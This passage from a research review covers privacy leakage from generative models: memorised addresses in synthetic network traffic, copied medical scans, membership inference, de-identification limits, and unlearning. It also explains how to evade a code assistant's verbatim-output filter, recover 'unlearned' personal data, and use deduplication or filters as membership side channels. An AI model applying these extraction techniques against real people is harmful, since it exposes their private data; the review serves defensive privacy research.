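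### Addresses and network maps in the output

The extraction attack prompted NetSSM and TrafficLLM with only a label for the type of traffic, such as "Netflix". An output counted as extractable if ten consecutive tokens matched the training data. On four of the five datasets, at least 40% of the outputs from both models were extractable, and on some datasets more than 80% were.

Ten tokens is a much lower threshold than the usual 50, and for TrafficLLM it amounts to ten hexadecimal digits, or only five bytes. The position of the matches is more worrying than their length. In NetSSM's output, they clustered at the start of the packet and around bytes 27 to 33. A packet begins with two MAC addresses, the hardware addresses of the sending and receiving devices. Bytes 27 to 34 of an ordinary packet hold the two IP addresses, so a ten-byte match starting at byte 27 reveals who was communicating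 with whom.

NetDiffusion had no extractable outputs, but this result is hard to interpret. Its tokens are bits, and ten bits have only 1,024 possible values, so almost any output should contain matches by chance. The comparison must have been stricter than the stated definition.

To measure how many addresses leaked, Tran and colleagues defined two quantities:

output coverage = real addresses in the output / all distinct addresses in the training data

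output confidence = real addresses in the output / all distinct addresses in the output

An address counts as real if it occurs in the training data, and each address counts once. Suppose a utility's captures contain 2,000 distinct addresses and its synthetic traffic contains 800, of which 700 also occur in the captures. Coverage is 700/2,000, or 35%, and confidence is 700/800, or 87.5%. The utility would use coverage to see how much of its network it had exposed. An intruder would care more about confidence, the share of synthetic addresses that belong to real machines. A generator that produced only 20 addresses, all real, would have 100% confidence and 1% coverage.

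For source IP addresses, NetSSM's confidence exceeded 80% on most datasets. Coverage exceeded 30% for NetSSM and TrafficLLM on two datasets, and 35% in the worst cases. Each dataset contains thousands of distinct addresses, so this level of coverage means that hundreds or more were exposed.

Some of these matches may be harmless. Millions of home routers use the address 192.168.1.1, so a generator trained on a different network would probably produce it too. Tran and colleagues don't report a comparison with such a generator. Common defaults can't explain a match on a full MAC address, which is normally unique to a device.

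The researchers also compared maps of the network, drawn from the 100 flows that carried the most data in the real traffic and the 100 that carried the most in the synthetic traffic. Each map showed addresses as points and conversations as lines. NetSSM reproduced up to 40% of the points and 35% of the lines on the IP maps. On the MAC maps, it reproduced up to 100% of both, so the synthetic traffic could contain the complete map of the heaviest conversations. NetShare revealed very little of the maps.

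A MAC map is easier to recover completely because it has fewer points. Traffic from outside carries the MAC address of the local router, so the map may show little more than a few devices grouped around that router. It would still be useful to an intruder because the first half of a MAC address identifies the manufacturer, which makes it easier to look up known weaknesses in the equipment.

Other header fields leak information through the distribution of their values. Windows machines usually start a packet's time-to-live counter at 128 and Linux machines at 64, so the mix of values shows which systems a company runs. Tran and colleagues compared the real and synthetic distributions using the earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one distribution must move, and how far, to turn it into the other. A distance of zero means the two are identical. NetSSM scored 0.10 for time to live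 and 0.05 for flow size, while NetShare scored 0.32 and 0.13.

The researchers count a low distance as a leak, but users of synthetic traffic want one, because traffic with the wrong mix of systems would be a poor test for a firewall. No defence can remove this leak without making the data less realistic.

### Why the busiest addresses leak most

In the synthetic traffic, the frequent items leaked most. On one of the service datasets, source addresses that appeared more than 1,000 times in the training traffic were much more likely to be reproduced than less frequent ones. Privacy concerns usually focus on rare records, because a model may have to memorise an unusual patient's record to make good predictions about similar patients.

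The two findings concern different kinds of data. A rare disease may fill a whole record that resembles no other, whereas an address is a short string that recurs in the same position across many packets, like an allergy line that a clinician copies from note to note. After one pass through the data, a model has also had little chance to store anything it processed only a few times. Training for ten passes instead of one made the leak worse, raising confidence for NetSSM and TrafficLLM and coverage for NetShare.

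The busiest addresses often belong to servers, routers and control systems, the machines an intruder would most like to find. But the addresses of ordinary employees' machines can also pass a thousand packets, because that many full-size packets carry only about 1.5 megabytes, which a laptop can receive while loading one web page.

Publishing less synthetic traffic would probably not reduce leakage much. When the researchers doubled the amount, neither coverage nor confidence rose, which suggests that the most heavily memorised addresses appear early in the output. The amount matters more for a secret that the model emits only once in 10,000 outputs, since every extra output makes it more likely to appear.

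### Membership or type of traffic

Tran and colleagues report that membership inference identified up to 88% of the training captures at a false positive rate of at most 1%, and that the AUC reached 0.80 or more on four datasets. NetSSM was the most vulnerable, followed by TrafficLLM. The attacks on those two models used the probability the model assigned to a capture's first packet. A recipient who has only a file of synthetic traffic can't calculate that probability, so these attacks need a generator that stays available as a service.

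The 88% is difficult to accept as a measure of membership because of how the researchers chose their comparison data. Each dataset sorts its captures by type, such as the kind of device or service. The researchers set aside every capture of two types as non-members, then split the captures of the remaining types in half and trained the generator on one half. They labelled the other half "member" and used it to teach the attack what members look like, although the generator had never trained on it. They then tested whether the attack could tell the real training captures from the captures of the two types they had set aside.

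A generator trained on traffic from doorbells and televisions but not printers will assign low probability to a printer's packets and fairly high probability to a new doorbell's, even if it memorised no particular doorbell. An attack could therefore pass the test by recognising familiar types of traffic, which is a version of the dataset-difference flaw in tests on language models. This attack had learnt to label captures of familiar types as members even when the generator had not been trained on them.

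Doubling the training data raised the true positive rate for NetSSM by as much as 0.5, which also fits this explanation. More data usually weakens memorisation of each record, but it would help a generator learn the types of traffic it was trained on and so distinguish them more clearly from unfamiliar types.

The researchers could check this by using the untrained half as the non-members in the final test and keeping all segments of an original capture in the same half. The current result shows that an attacker may be able to learn which types of traffic a generator trained on, but not that an attacker could pick out a single capture. The traffic types can themselves be sensitive, for instance if one comes from a particular piece of malware. The flaw does not affect the extraction and address results, which do not depend on this split.

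### The cost of hiding addresses and adding noise

Tran and colleagues then changed the training traffic in five ways and retrained NetSSM each time. They replaced every address with one constant, swapped each address consistently for an invented one, or set the last bits of each address to zero (8 bits for IP addresses and 12 for MAC addresses). The other two versions kept the addresses but added random noise to header fields such as time to live. A smaller privacy budget, ε, means more noise.

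Each pair in the table gives the result for captures with many conversations, then for captures with only one. A negative number means less leakage in the first three columns and lower quality in the last two. Fidelity compares the distributions of addresses, ports and protocols in real and synthetic traffic. Accuracy is how well a classifier trained on the synthetic traffic recognises real devices or services, and the researchers measured it only for single conversations.

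| Change to the training traffic | Membership inference | Extraction | Header statistics | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constant address | −0.03 / −0.38 | −0.43 / −0.91 | +0.02 / +0.11 | −0.15 / −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Invented addresses | −0.18 / −0.14 | −0.43 / −0.91 | 0.00 / +0.02 | −0.14 / −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Last bits set to zero | +0.02 / −0.23 | −0.43 / −0.91 | +0.03 / +0.04 | −0.06 / 0.00 | −0.04 |
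| Noise, ε = 0.1 | +0.07 / −0.03 | −0.08 / 0.00 | −0.11 / −0.07 | −0.03 / −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Noise, ε = 1 | +0.02 / +0.01 | +0.04 / 0.00 | −0.08 / −0.05 | −0.03 / +0.01 | −0.01 |

All three changes to the addresses cut extraction to zero, which suggests that the earlier matches depended on the network's own addresses and not on header bytes found in any traffic. The result does not show that NetSSM memorised less, because the model may have copied the altered captures as faithfully as before. With one constant address, every altered packet contains the same run of bytes, which a generator would certainly reproduce, so the zero must come from comparing the output with the original captures.

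Replacing real addresses with invented ones preserves the structure of the network. Someone who recognises one machine, perhaps because the busiest one must be the router, can start to work out the others. Setting the last bits of each address to zero hides the individual machine but still reveals its subnet and manufacturer. This reduced accuracy by four percentage points, compared with eleven for the constant address.

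By contrast, noise made header statistics less revealing and changed accuracy by no more than two points, but it had little effect on extraction because it did not change the addresses. A company that wants both protections would have to combine the two methods, which the researchers tested only separately. The membership column has the same problem as the attack used to produce it, so it is a weak guide to which measure works best.

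Tran and colleagues recommend treating synthetic traces as security-sensitive data. They would allow detailed generators such as NetSSM inside a trusted organisation, but prefer coarser generators, hidden addresses and added noise for data shared outside it.

### Location traces

Developers of location-trace generators rarely test them for privacy. Bouras and colleagues reviewed representative generators and found no privacy tests for those built on diffusion models or variational autoencoders. The developers of four GAN-based generators had run some kind of privacy test, but none had used membership inference.

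The researchers therefore ran their own attacks on four generators, with full access to the weights. They attacked the GANs using the discriminator, because an overfitted discriminator rates a trace as more likely to be real if the trace was in its training data. For the diffusion models, they added noise to a trace, measured the model's error in predicting that noise, and averaged the error over 50 noise levels. A low error suggests that the trace was in the training data.

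| Generator | Type | Training data | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoveSim | GAN | GeoLife traces | 0.700 |
| LSTM-TrajGAN | GAN | Foursquare check-ins in New York | 0.503 |
| DiffTraj | Diffusion | Taxi trips in Chengdu | 0.501 |
| Diff-RNTraj | Diffusion | Taxi trips in Chengdu | 0.495 |

Only the attack on MoveSim did better than guessing, but the other three scores are weak evidence of safety. The attacks were uncalibrated, so they may have missed leaks that a likelihood-ratio attack would find. An AUC can also be near 0.5 even when a few people are fully exposed. Bouras and colleagues do not say how they chose the held-out traces, so part of MoveSim's 0.70 score could come from differences between the training and held-out traces.

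A model that predicts a person's next location can also generate a trace if someone feeds its predictions back into it, so the mobility predictors that Kouam and colleagues tested raise the same problem. In the reconstruction tests, the attacker knew the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a three-day trace and searched the model's predictions for the rest. In another test, the attacker knew only a person's home and tried to find the workplace. This was easier when the model had memorised the person's home and workplace as a pair, though the effect was less clear in Shenzhen and the Japanese city than in Shanghai.

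Memorisation varied greatly between models. The table gives the average position of a training trace among similar traces from outside the training data, where 0 is the top. A model without memorisation would average 0.5.

| Model (Shenzhen data) | Correct next location | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-Flashback | 32.0% | 0.05 |
| LSTM, 24 hours of history | 89.7% | 0.10 |
| Second-order Markov chain | 91.3% | 0.25 |
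| DeepMove, attention to recent days | 92.7% | 0.28 |
| LSTPM | 86.5% | 0.32 |

DeepMove was the most accurate model and memorised less than most of the others. Graph-Flashback, a very small network, was the least accurate and memorised the most. On these data, an operator could choose a model that memorises less without losing accuracy, but choosing a small one would not prevent memorisation. Even the Markov chain, which only counts how often each place follows a given pair of places, gave higher probability to its training traces.

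### Copied patient scans

Image generators can copy patients' scans. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dar and colleagues tested generators on several collections of medical scans. The generators had memorised the records of more than 37% of patients, and nearly 70% of the generated scans were copies of a patient's scan. The second figure can be higher because a generator may copy the same patient's scans many times. Radiologists confirmed copies that the software had found.

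A brain scan can identify a patient even without a name attached, because the folds of the brain differ from person to person. Earlier researchers matched patients by their anatomy with 100% accuracy. The match requires another scan of the same patient, so the danger comes mainly from people who have one, such as staff at another hospital or an insurer.

These rates do not apply to every medical generator. Small collections, duplicate scans, long training and text prompts all tend to increase memorisation. But medical collections are often small, so an ordinary hospital project may well meet some of these conditions. Dar and colleagues also found memorisation in other types of generator, whose lower-quality images made the copies harder to recognise.

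### Distance to the closest record

An organisation that wants to check its synthetic data before release will often measure how close each synthetic record comes to a real one:

d(s) = smallest distance between the synthetic record s and any training record

If many synthetic records are at almost zero distance from a training record, the generator is probably copying. A better test also measures the distance to held-out records, which are real records that the generator never trained on. If the training and held-out sets are the same size, a generator that learnt only general patterns should produce records that are closer to a training record than to a held-out one about half the time.

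A synthetic dataset can pass the distance test even if it contains exact copies of real records. Suppose a hospital generates 10,000 synthetic patients, 100 of which are exact copies of real ones. If the other 9,900 split evenly, 5,050 records, or 50.5%, are nearer to the training data than to held-out data. Chance alone typically moves this share by half a percentage point, so the result looks normal. The median distance hardly changes either, because the copies make up only 1% of the file.

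The result also depends on how the tester defines distance. Scardace and colleagues tested this on scans. They deliberately trained a generator to memorise by adding up to 15 copies of each scan to the training data, training for longer and giving each scan its own caption with an identification number. This gave them many copies on which to test detection methods, but the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary generators copy. Three people sorted 8,780 pairs of real and synthetic scans into exact copies, near copies and unrelated images. The table shows the share of exact copies that each method found.

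| Method | Scans aligned | After small rotations, flips and contrast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | 77.7% | 0% |
| Image distance | 83.6% | 1.6% |
| DeepSSIM++, the researchers' method | 68.6% | 58.5% |

SSIM compares the local patterns in two images position by position, so it gives a slightly rotated copy a low similarity score even though a doctor would still recognise the same brain. DeepSSIM++, a neural network trained to ignore such changes, still missed about four in ten exact copies, although it classified some of those as near copies.

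Measuring how far synthetic data is from real data can miss leaks in both tables and network traffic. A synthetic patient may share a rare diagnosis, a village and a year of birth with a real patient but count as distant because ten other columns differ. Likewise, a synthetic capture with invented timings and packet sizes can be far from every real capture and still contain the company's real MAC addresses.

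The test also covers only the file, so it can miss what the generator would produce later. It is weak evidence about the risk of membership inference, which works even when a model has almost no chance of reproducing a record.

Organisations sometimes delete synthetic records that are too close to real ones, and Mustaquim and colleagues recommend removing or altering the closest cases. Deleting them can create a new leak. Suppose an outsider has a copy of one patient's record and can generate unlimited synthetic records. Based on the surrounding synthetic records, they expect about 20 very close to the patient's, but they find none. If the generator produced records there at the expected rate, the chance of finding none would be about two in a billion. The gap shows that the filter removed synthetic records there because they were too close to a real patient's.

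### Typical records and clusters

A small distance does not prove that a generator copied anyone's record. Mustaquim and colleagues tested six generators on four datasets, covering US census respondents, bank customers, telephone customers and drug use. For each dataset, they generated as many synthetic rows as there were real ones, grouped similar synthetic rows into clusters, and took the most central row of each cluster. An attacker could do all this without any real data. The researchers then used the real data to measure how far each central row lay from the nearest real record. The table gives the median distance, after scaling the columns to make them comparable.

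| Generator | Census | Bank | Telephone | Drug use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GReaT (language model) | 0.000 | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.047 |
| CTGAN | 0.017 | 0.053 | 0.048 | 1.416 |
| TVAE (variational autoencoder) | 0.017 | 0.046 | 0.134 | 0.163 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion) | 0.017 | 0.193 | 0.016 | 0.061 |
| PrivBayes (differentially private) | 0.014 | 0.051 | 0.483 | 2.457 |
| PATE-GAN (differentially private) | 0.114 | 0.463 | 0.038 | 0.207 |

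At least half of GReaT's central rows on the census data were practically identical to a real record. PATE-GAN's rows were usually farther from real records, but differential privacy did not guarantee this. PrivBayes, which is also differentially private, came closer to the census records than CTGAN, which is not. The researchers report in their summary that fewer than 10% of the private generators' central rows were within 0.1 of a real record, but their own distances imply a share of at least 90% for PrivBayes on the census data.

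All the generators trained on the full tables, so the experiment has no held-out records for comparison. A central row is the most typical one in its cluster. The census table has about 49,000 people and 14 attributes, so several people may share a typical combination of age, job and education, and a synthetic row that matches it may expose none of them. Keeping half the people out of training would have shown whether the central rows lay closer to the half that the generator used. Without that comparison, the results show that synthetic data preserve the clusters in the real data, but not that an attacker can tell who was in the table.

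Clusters in synthetic data can be sensitive even when individual records are protected. An outsider who finds a tight cluster among a bank's synthetic customers may have discovered a segment that the bank treats differently. Differential privacy limits the effect of any one customer's record, so a cluster of a thousand customers will normally still appear in the synthetic data.

### Mixing real and synthetic records

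In *When T2I Synthetic Data Backfires*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) found that adding synthetic data to a training set can make the real records easier to detect. This matters for a company with few real records, which may add synthetic ones to enlarge its training data and hope that they also hide the real ones. The study used image classifiers trained on 100 real pictures and 400 from a text-to-image generator per class. Because these were classifiers, the results do not carry over directly to generative models.

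Their explanation is geometric. A neural network can turn each picture into a list of numbers, which makes it a point in space, and the pictures of a class form a cloud around a centre. Generated pictures share small regularities that photographs lack, so the centre of their cloud lies some distance δ from the centre of the real one. With λ synthetic pictures for each real one,

distance from the real centre to the centre of the mixture = λ / (1 + λ) × δ

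With four synthetic pictures for each real one, the centre of the mixture lies 80% of the way from the real centre to the synthetic centre. Real pictures that used to be typical now lie near the edge of their class, and the classifier tends to memorise such unusual cases. The extra data also reduce overfitting, which makes memorisation less likely. If the generated pictures are realistic enough, the distance δ between the two centres is small, and the reduction in overfitting can outweigh the effect of the shift.

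The largest experiment covered 100 classes of everyday images. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the RMIA attack identified 12.0% of the real training pictures when the classifier was trained on them alone, and 21.2% when synthetic pictures were added. When enough real pictures were added instead to match the accuracy of the mixed classifier, the attack identified only 7.9%, so the synthetic origin of the added pictures mattered, not just the larger amount of data.

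Other results were mixed. On satellite images, every attack's AUC changed by less than one point. With a generator fine-tuned to produce very similar pictures of ten classes, one attack's AUC fell by two points. On ten celebrities' faces, one attack's true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate rose from 1.6% to 9.5%, while RMIA's fell from 3.6% to 0.8%. The face classifiers had only 1,000 real training pictures. If the test used about as many pictures from outside the training set, that false positive rate allows roughly one false alarm, so these results can change a lot by chance.

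The classifiers also fitted their training pictures almost perfectly, but the one trained only on the real pictures of the 100 classes recognised fewer than half of the new pictures. A model with less overfitting would probably leak less in both versions. The risk from adding synthetic data therefore seems real but depends on the case, and an organisation would have to measure it by attacking models trained with and without it.

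A dishonest supplier of the image generator could make the effect stronger. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a generator so that its pictures of one chosen person always included a feature that is rare in real photographs of that person, such as a particular accessory. This moved the distribution of synthetic pictures further from that of the real ones. At the strict false positive rate, an attack found 26.0% of that person's real pictures, up from 4.0%. The classifier recognised the person better than one trained only on the real pictures, so the customer would have no reason to suspect tampering.

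Training only on synthetic records does not guarantee privacy either. Li and colleagues describe an earlier claim about "condensed" datasets, in which an algorithm compresses a real collection into a much smaller artificial one. The claim was that a model trained on condensed data resists membership inference because no real record enters its training. Carlini and colleagues compared the results with a proper baseline and found no statistically significant privacy gain. Copied details can also pass from one model to the next. NetSSM's synthetic traffic contains real hardware addresses, so an intrusion detector trained on it may memorise them too.

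## Cleaning data before training and blocking leaks afterwards

The company's hardware addresses could pass into the intrusion detector only because nobody removed them from the captures first. An organisation can remove sensitive details before training, make the model less likely to store them, block them in its output, or keep the records out of training altogether. None of these measures has a mathematical guarantee like that of differential privacy. Each has been tested only against the attacks that researchers happened to try.

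### Deduplication

Models are most likely to memorise passages that are repeated in the training data, and deduplication software deletes these repeats at little cost. In work that Xiong and colleagues review, memorisation grew faster than the number of copies, and models rarely memorised a sequence with few copies.

Standard deduplication tools look for long shared passages, typically of 50 tokens or more, so they miss a short secret repeated across otherwise different records. In *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, Joshi and Smith (2025) counted 24,480 different email addresses in 10,000 messages from the Enron collection. The most common address appeared 879 times. When they deleted the message headers that contained repeated addresses, the fine-tuned model leaked about 70% fewer addresses. Its perplexity, the exponential of its loss, rose by 24%, so it predicted text noticeably worse.

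Repetition may matter less in some archives. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on 26,306 German discharge summaries. The number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they extracted it. This is limited evidence against deduplication, because they counted every output that matched any name in the dataset, and the model produced 9,638 such matches before fine-tuning and 11,754 after. Many of the matches were probably common names that the model would have produced anyway.

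*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) adds that deduplication can reveal who is in the data, because whether one person's record is kept can depend on another's. Suppose the software keeps the older of two near-identical chats. An attacker who has a customer's chat submits a near copy that also contains an invented phrase. If the customer's chat is in the data, the software deletes the copy and the model never learns the phrase. The attacker then only has to test whether the model learned the phrase, which they can choose to be easy to detect.

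### Finding names, numbers and passwords

Tools that strip identifiers from text combine several kinds of detector. Patterns catch identifiers with a fixed format, such as phone numbers. A named-entity recogniser is a model trained on labelled text to mark names and places, and a general language model can do the same when given instructions. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, combined all three in a free tool for clinical notes. The language model runs on one graphics card inside the hospital, so no text leaves the site.

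The table gives results on nursing notes in which realistic fake identifiers had replaced the real ones. Recall is the share of identifiers that a detector finds, and precision is the share of the items it flags that are identifiers.

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Recogniser trained on clinical notes | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Language model | 95.6% | 87.6% |
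| Recogniser and language model together | 98.7% | 57.1% |

Burkin developed the tool on these notes and tested it on others from the same collection. The most complete combination missed 10 of 889 identifiers, but almost half of the passages it flagged contained no identifiers. On 494 longer discharge summaries, it missed 4.7% of 29,023 identifiers, or nearly three per summary. Almost all the missed identifiers were names that Burkin had inserted in place of placeholders that didn't indicate what they had replaced.

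A high recall can still leave most records unclean, because a record is clean only if the tool finds everything in it. If a record contains n identifiers and the tool finds each with probability r, independently of the others, then

chance that the record comes out clean = rⁿ

The summaries contained about 59 identifiers each. If misses were independent, about half of the summaries would be fully de-identified at a recall of 98.9%, and only about 6% at 95.3%. Misses tend to cluster in difficult records, so the true shares are probably higher.

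Recall at one hospital is also a poor guide to recall at another. Burkin cites a recogniser that found 39% of the names in nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. A second check does not always help either. When the language model reviewed its own findings, it discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers.

Pattern matching can find access keys that begin with a standard prefix, and it can find passwords in configuration files because the files usually label them. A password that a technician typed into a support chat is harder to find because it looks like any other odd word. Scanners can flag strings that seem random, but they also flag serial numbers. An organisation can change its passwords before it trains on old records, so that any leaked ones are useless, but it can't do the same for personal details such as a patient's date of birth.

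### A ticket without names

Perfect detection would not solve the problem either. Consider an invented support ticket after cleaning:

> Customer [NAME], account [NUMBER], wants to leave the night tariff. She runs the bakery on the island and her ovens start at 3 a.m. No calls on Monday, Wednesday or Friday mornings, as she is on the mainland for dialysis. Engineer to bring the new meter on the first ferry after the regatta.

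Anyone who lives on the island would recognize her and learn that she has kidney failure. A stranger would first have to work out which island has one bakery, a regatta and a ferry, which might take a few searches. No standard detector would have flagged any of these details. Burkin's tool has a rule that keeps times and weekdays because the US health privacy standard it follows permits them.

Such searches no longer take much human effort. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built an agent that re-identified Hacker News users and participants in an Anthropic interview project from pseudonymous text alone. To match two collections of text, they had a language model extract identifying details from each person's writing, search the other collection for similar people and then reason over the best candidates. The same method could be used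 to match a support archive with a local forum, although someone with one support ticket is harder to match than people who post a lot about themselves.

An editor could change the ticket to "runs a small food business in a remote area and has regular medical appointments". That protects the baker, but it also removes what the model might have learnt about scheduling engineers around ferries.

### Consistent pseudonyms

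The cleaning software can replace sensitive values with invented ones of the same kind instead of placeholders. A real name that the detector misses then looks like the invented names around it, whereas it would stand out among placeholders.

The next choice is whether the same person always gets the same invented name. A consistent pseudonym lets the model learn that a customer's complaint in May followed a faulty repair in March. But it also links all of that customer's records, so anyone who recognises her in one ticket can read the others. Invented network addresses have the same weakness because they preserve the structure of the network. If the model does not need a customer's history, keeping pseudonyms consistent within a record and changing them between records is a reasonable compromise.

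If the software derives each pseudonym from a phone number using a public formula, an outsider can run the formula on every possible number and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the formula prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Pseudonyms do little to prevent membership inference, because the model can still learn the rest of the record. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites a demonstration that de-identified clinical notes remain vulnerable to this attack.

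### Changing what the model learns

Joshi and Smith's method, randomised masked fine-tuning, leaves the first occurrence of each email address unchanged and replaces every later one with an invented address that keeps one randomly chosen part of the original. For example, kay.mann@enron.com might become bob.mann@yahoo.org. The model still learns what an email address looks like and where it belongs in a message, but it processes the full original address only once per pass through the training data.

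Randomised masking raised perplexity by 6%, compared with 24% for deduplication, and cut leaks by about 81%, compared with 69%. Even ordinary fine-tuning leaked few addresses, on average 0.308% of the 24,480, or about 75. With randomised masking, the model leaked about 12. But the researchers prompted the model with 16,000 ordinary web passages, while an attacker who knew a person's name would ask about that person. Every address also remains in the data once, and nobody tested the method on other kinds of detail.

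A method from September 2026 does not need to know which details are sensitive. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, split the records at random into two halves and train a reference model on one. They then train the model they want to release on the other half, with an extra penalty:

loss for a token = −ln p + w × max(0, ln p − ln r − t)

Here p is the probability the new model gives the token, and r is the reference model's probability. The weight w sets the strength of the penalty, and t is a threshold, usually zero. Suppose the next token is part of the baker's account number, with p = 0.9 and r = 0.1. If w is 1, the two terms in ln p cancel and the loss stays at −ln 0.1, or 2.3, however high p gets, so training no longer raises p. If w is 2, training lowers p. For an ordinary word that both models predict equally well, the penalty is close to zero and training continues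 as usual.

The tests used student essays containing real names and contact details, and medical cases with invented patient identifiers added. For the medical cases, the attacker supplied the identifier and tried to learn the diagnosis. The leak score is 2 × |AUC − 0.5| for the most successful of four membership tests, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows one setting of each defence.

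| Defence | Essays: loss on new text | Essays: leak score | Medical cases: loss on new cases | Medical cases: leak score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 3.48 | 0.62 | 2.07 | 0.84 |
| Leaving some tokens out of the loss | 3.59 | 0.52 | 2.34 | 0.69 |
| LoRA | 3.36 | 0.21 | 3.11 | 0.24 |
| Differentially private training | 3.73 | 0.17 | 3.93 | 0.18 |
| TRAP | 3.54 | 0.16 | 2.92 | 0.24 |

On the essays, plain LoRA prevented leaks almost as well as TRAP and predicted new text better. Combining the two gave a loss of 3.37 and a leak score of 0.17. On the medical cases, TRAP was the best of the strong defences, but it raised the loss considerably from the 2.28 measured without any defence. The researchers' summary that TRAP does little harm to performance therefore fits the essays better than the medical cases. The medical test had only 20 training cases, and scores up to about 0.26 could be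 due to chance.

TRAP is most useful for rare records, which early stopping protects least. In one experiment, 20 of 2,000 training records held a random number that the model could learn only by memorising it. TRAP with LoRA reduced the leak score to between 0.11 and 0.16 without increasing the loss, while LoRA alone at its highest rank left it at 0.51.

The comparison with a reference model fails if both halves of the data contain the same secret. A router password that appears in every backup would raise r along with p, so the penalty would never apply. An organisation would have to remove duplicates before splitting the data and keep everything about one person in the same half. The released model also learns from only half the data, and the researchers did not test attackers who train their own reference models.

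### Output filters

The organisation can also check what a finished model writes. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had an option that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes ways around it. When variables were renamed in French, Copilot produced a famous function in full with French names. Starting the prompt with a comment symbol also worked.

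They then built a stricter filter to test whether the idea could work at all. Before the model emits a token, the filter checks whether it would complete a run of ten tokens found in the training data, and if so the model has to choose another. This blocks every exact ten-token copy, but models often wrote nearly the same passage with a changed comma, a misspelling or "&" for "and". The researchers found up to twice as much memorised text when they counted close matches as well as exact ones. Their similarity score probably includes some passages that a reader wouldn't call copies. The models tested were older, but newer ones are better at following instructions such as "write the digits as words", which makes the filter easier to evade.

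This kind of filter suits long passages better than personal data. An account number may be only three or four tokens long, so the model can reveal it in a new sentence without repeating ten tokens of the original chat. To save space, the researchers stored only runs that occurred more than once in the training data. That cut the filter for an 800-gigabyte collection from 40.5 to 1.6 gigabytes, but a company that did the same would leave every secret that occurs only once out of its filter.

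An attacker can also use an exact-match filter to confirm that a passage was in the training data, by asking the model to repeat the passage and seeing whether the filter blocks it. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* reports near-perfect membership inference against filtered models. A filter that blocks anything shaped like an account number, real or invented, avoids this problem because its behaviour does not depend on the training data, but neither kind of filter stops an attacker who has the model weights.

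### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove a record's influence from a model already trained on it. Retraining the model without the record does this exactly. This is often affordable for a LoRA adapter trained on 5,000 chats, and the electricity supplier could rerun its fine-tuning every month without the chats that customers had asked it to delete. Retraining a large base model for each request would cost far too much, so researchers have developed approximate methods.

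The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the unwanted record:

new weights = old weights + step size × gradient on the record

This soon damages the model, so most versions add a term that preserves its behaviour on other data. Other methods teach the model to refuse, or find the weights that matter most for the record and shrink them.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested five unlearning methods on models that had memorised the details of 400 invented people. After one form of gradient ascent, a model asked for a postcode produced nonsense. The researchers then recovered nearly 97% of the postcodes by considering only letters and digits and picking the one the model rated least likely at each position.

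The trick works because gradient ascent lowers the probability of the right answer. If every digit had a probability near 0.01 except the 7, which had one in a billion, the 7 would stand out. Hu and colleagues ran the same procedure on a model trained without the details and recovered nothing beyond chance, so the information came from the supposedly cleaned model. However, their scoring counts matching characters, and the postcode test covered only five people.

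Teaching the model to say "I don't know" hid the answers even less securely. On questions about year of birth, the error score was 0.82 when the model answered freely and 0.03 when it could choose only digits. Negative preference optimisation resisted the attacks better, although a wider search still beat random guessing. All these attacks need token probabilities and knowledge of the answer's format, so someone who sees only the chatbot's text could not run them.

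Szep and colleagues found that unlearning and preference training, which rewards a model for masking names, gave more consistent results than the other defences they tried on medical and financial text. They applied unlearning to one set of names and tested on different ones, so the improvement must come partly from the model becoming less likely to produce names in general. That is useful in a chatbot, but it does not remove anyone's record.

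Removed data can also return through routine compression. Companies often round a model's weights to 4 bits to make it cheaper to run. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) found that this restored forgotten content in models that had passed their checks at 16 bits, while rounding to 8 bits did not. *QUAIL* (2026) explains why. Suppose rounding allows only multiples of 0.1, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so compression undoes the change.

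How much forgotten content returns depends on the method and the data. Compression alone recovered little of the personal data in Hu and colleagues' tests. With the newer unlearning method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the verbatim recall score from 1.1 to 5.8 on news articles but left it at 0.9 on books. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that further training, even on harmless data, can also bring forgotten content back.

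### Auditing what a model has forgotten

Ideally, an auditor would check whether a model has unlearned a record by comparing its outputs with those of a model retrained without that record. Failing the model whenever the outputs differ is too strict, as Ribero, Schrab and Gretton showed in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026). They retrained a small image classifier twice without ten chosen images, changing only the batch size or the number of training steps. The strict test flagged both versions, although neither had been trained on the images.

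Their alternative, which Google published in June 2026, uses the original model as a third point of comparison. The unlearned model passes unless there is statistical evidence that

distance to the retrained model > distance to the original model

Both retrained classifiers now passed, but only training on random labels passed among the four simplified unlearning methods. Further training on the remaining images, removing weights and shrinking selected weights all failed. Ribero (2026) cautions in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* that results from these basic versions do not show how the methods would rank in practice.

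A pass means, in effect, that the model has moved more than halfway towards one retrained without the images, so some trace of them may remain. The test also needs that retrained model, which unlearning is meant to avoid. It is better suited to choosing a method on a small model than to certifying each deletion from a large one.

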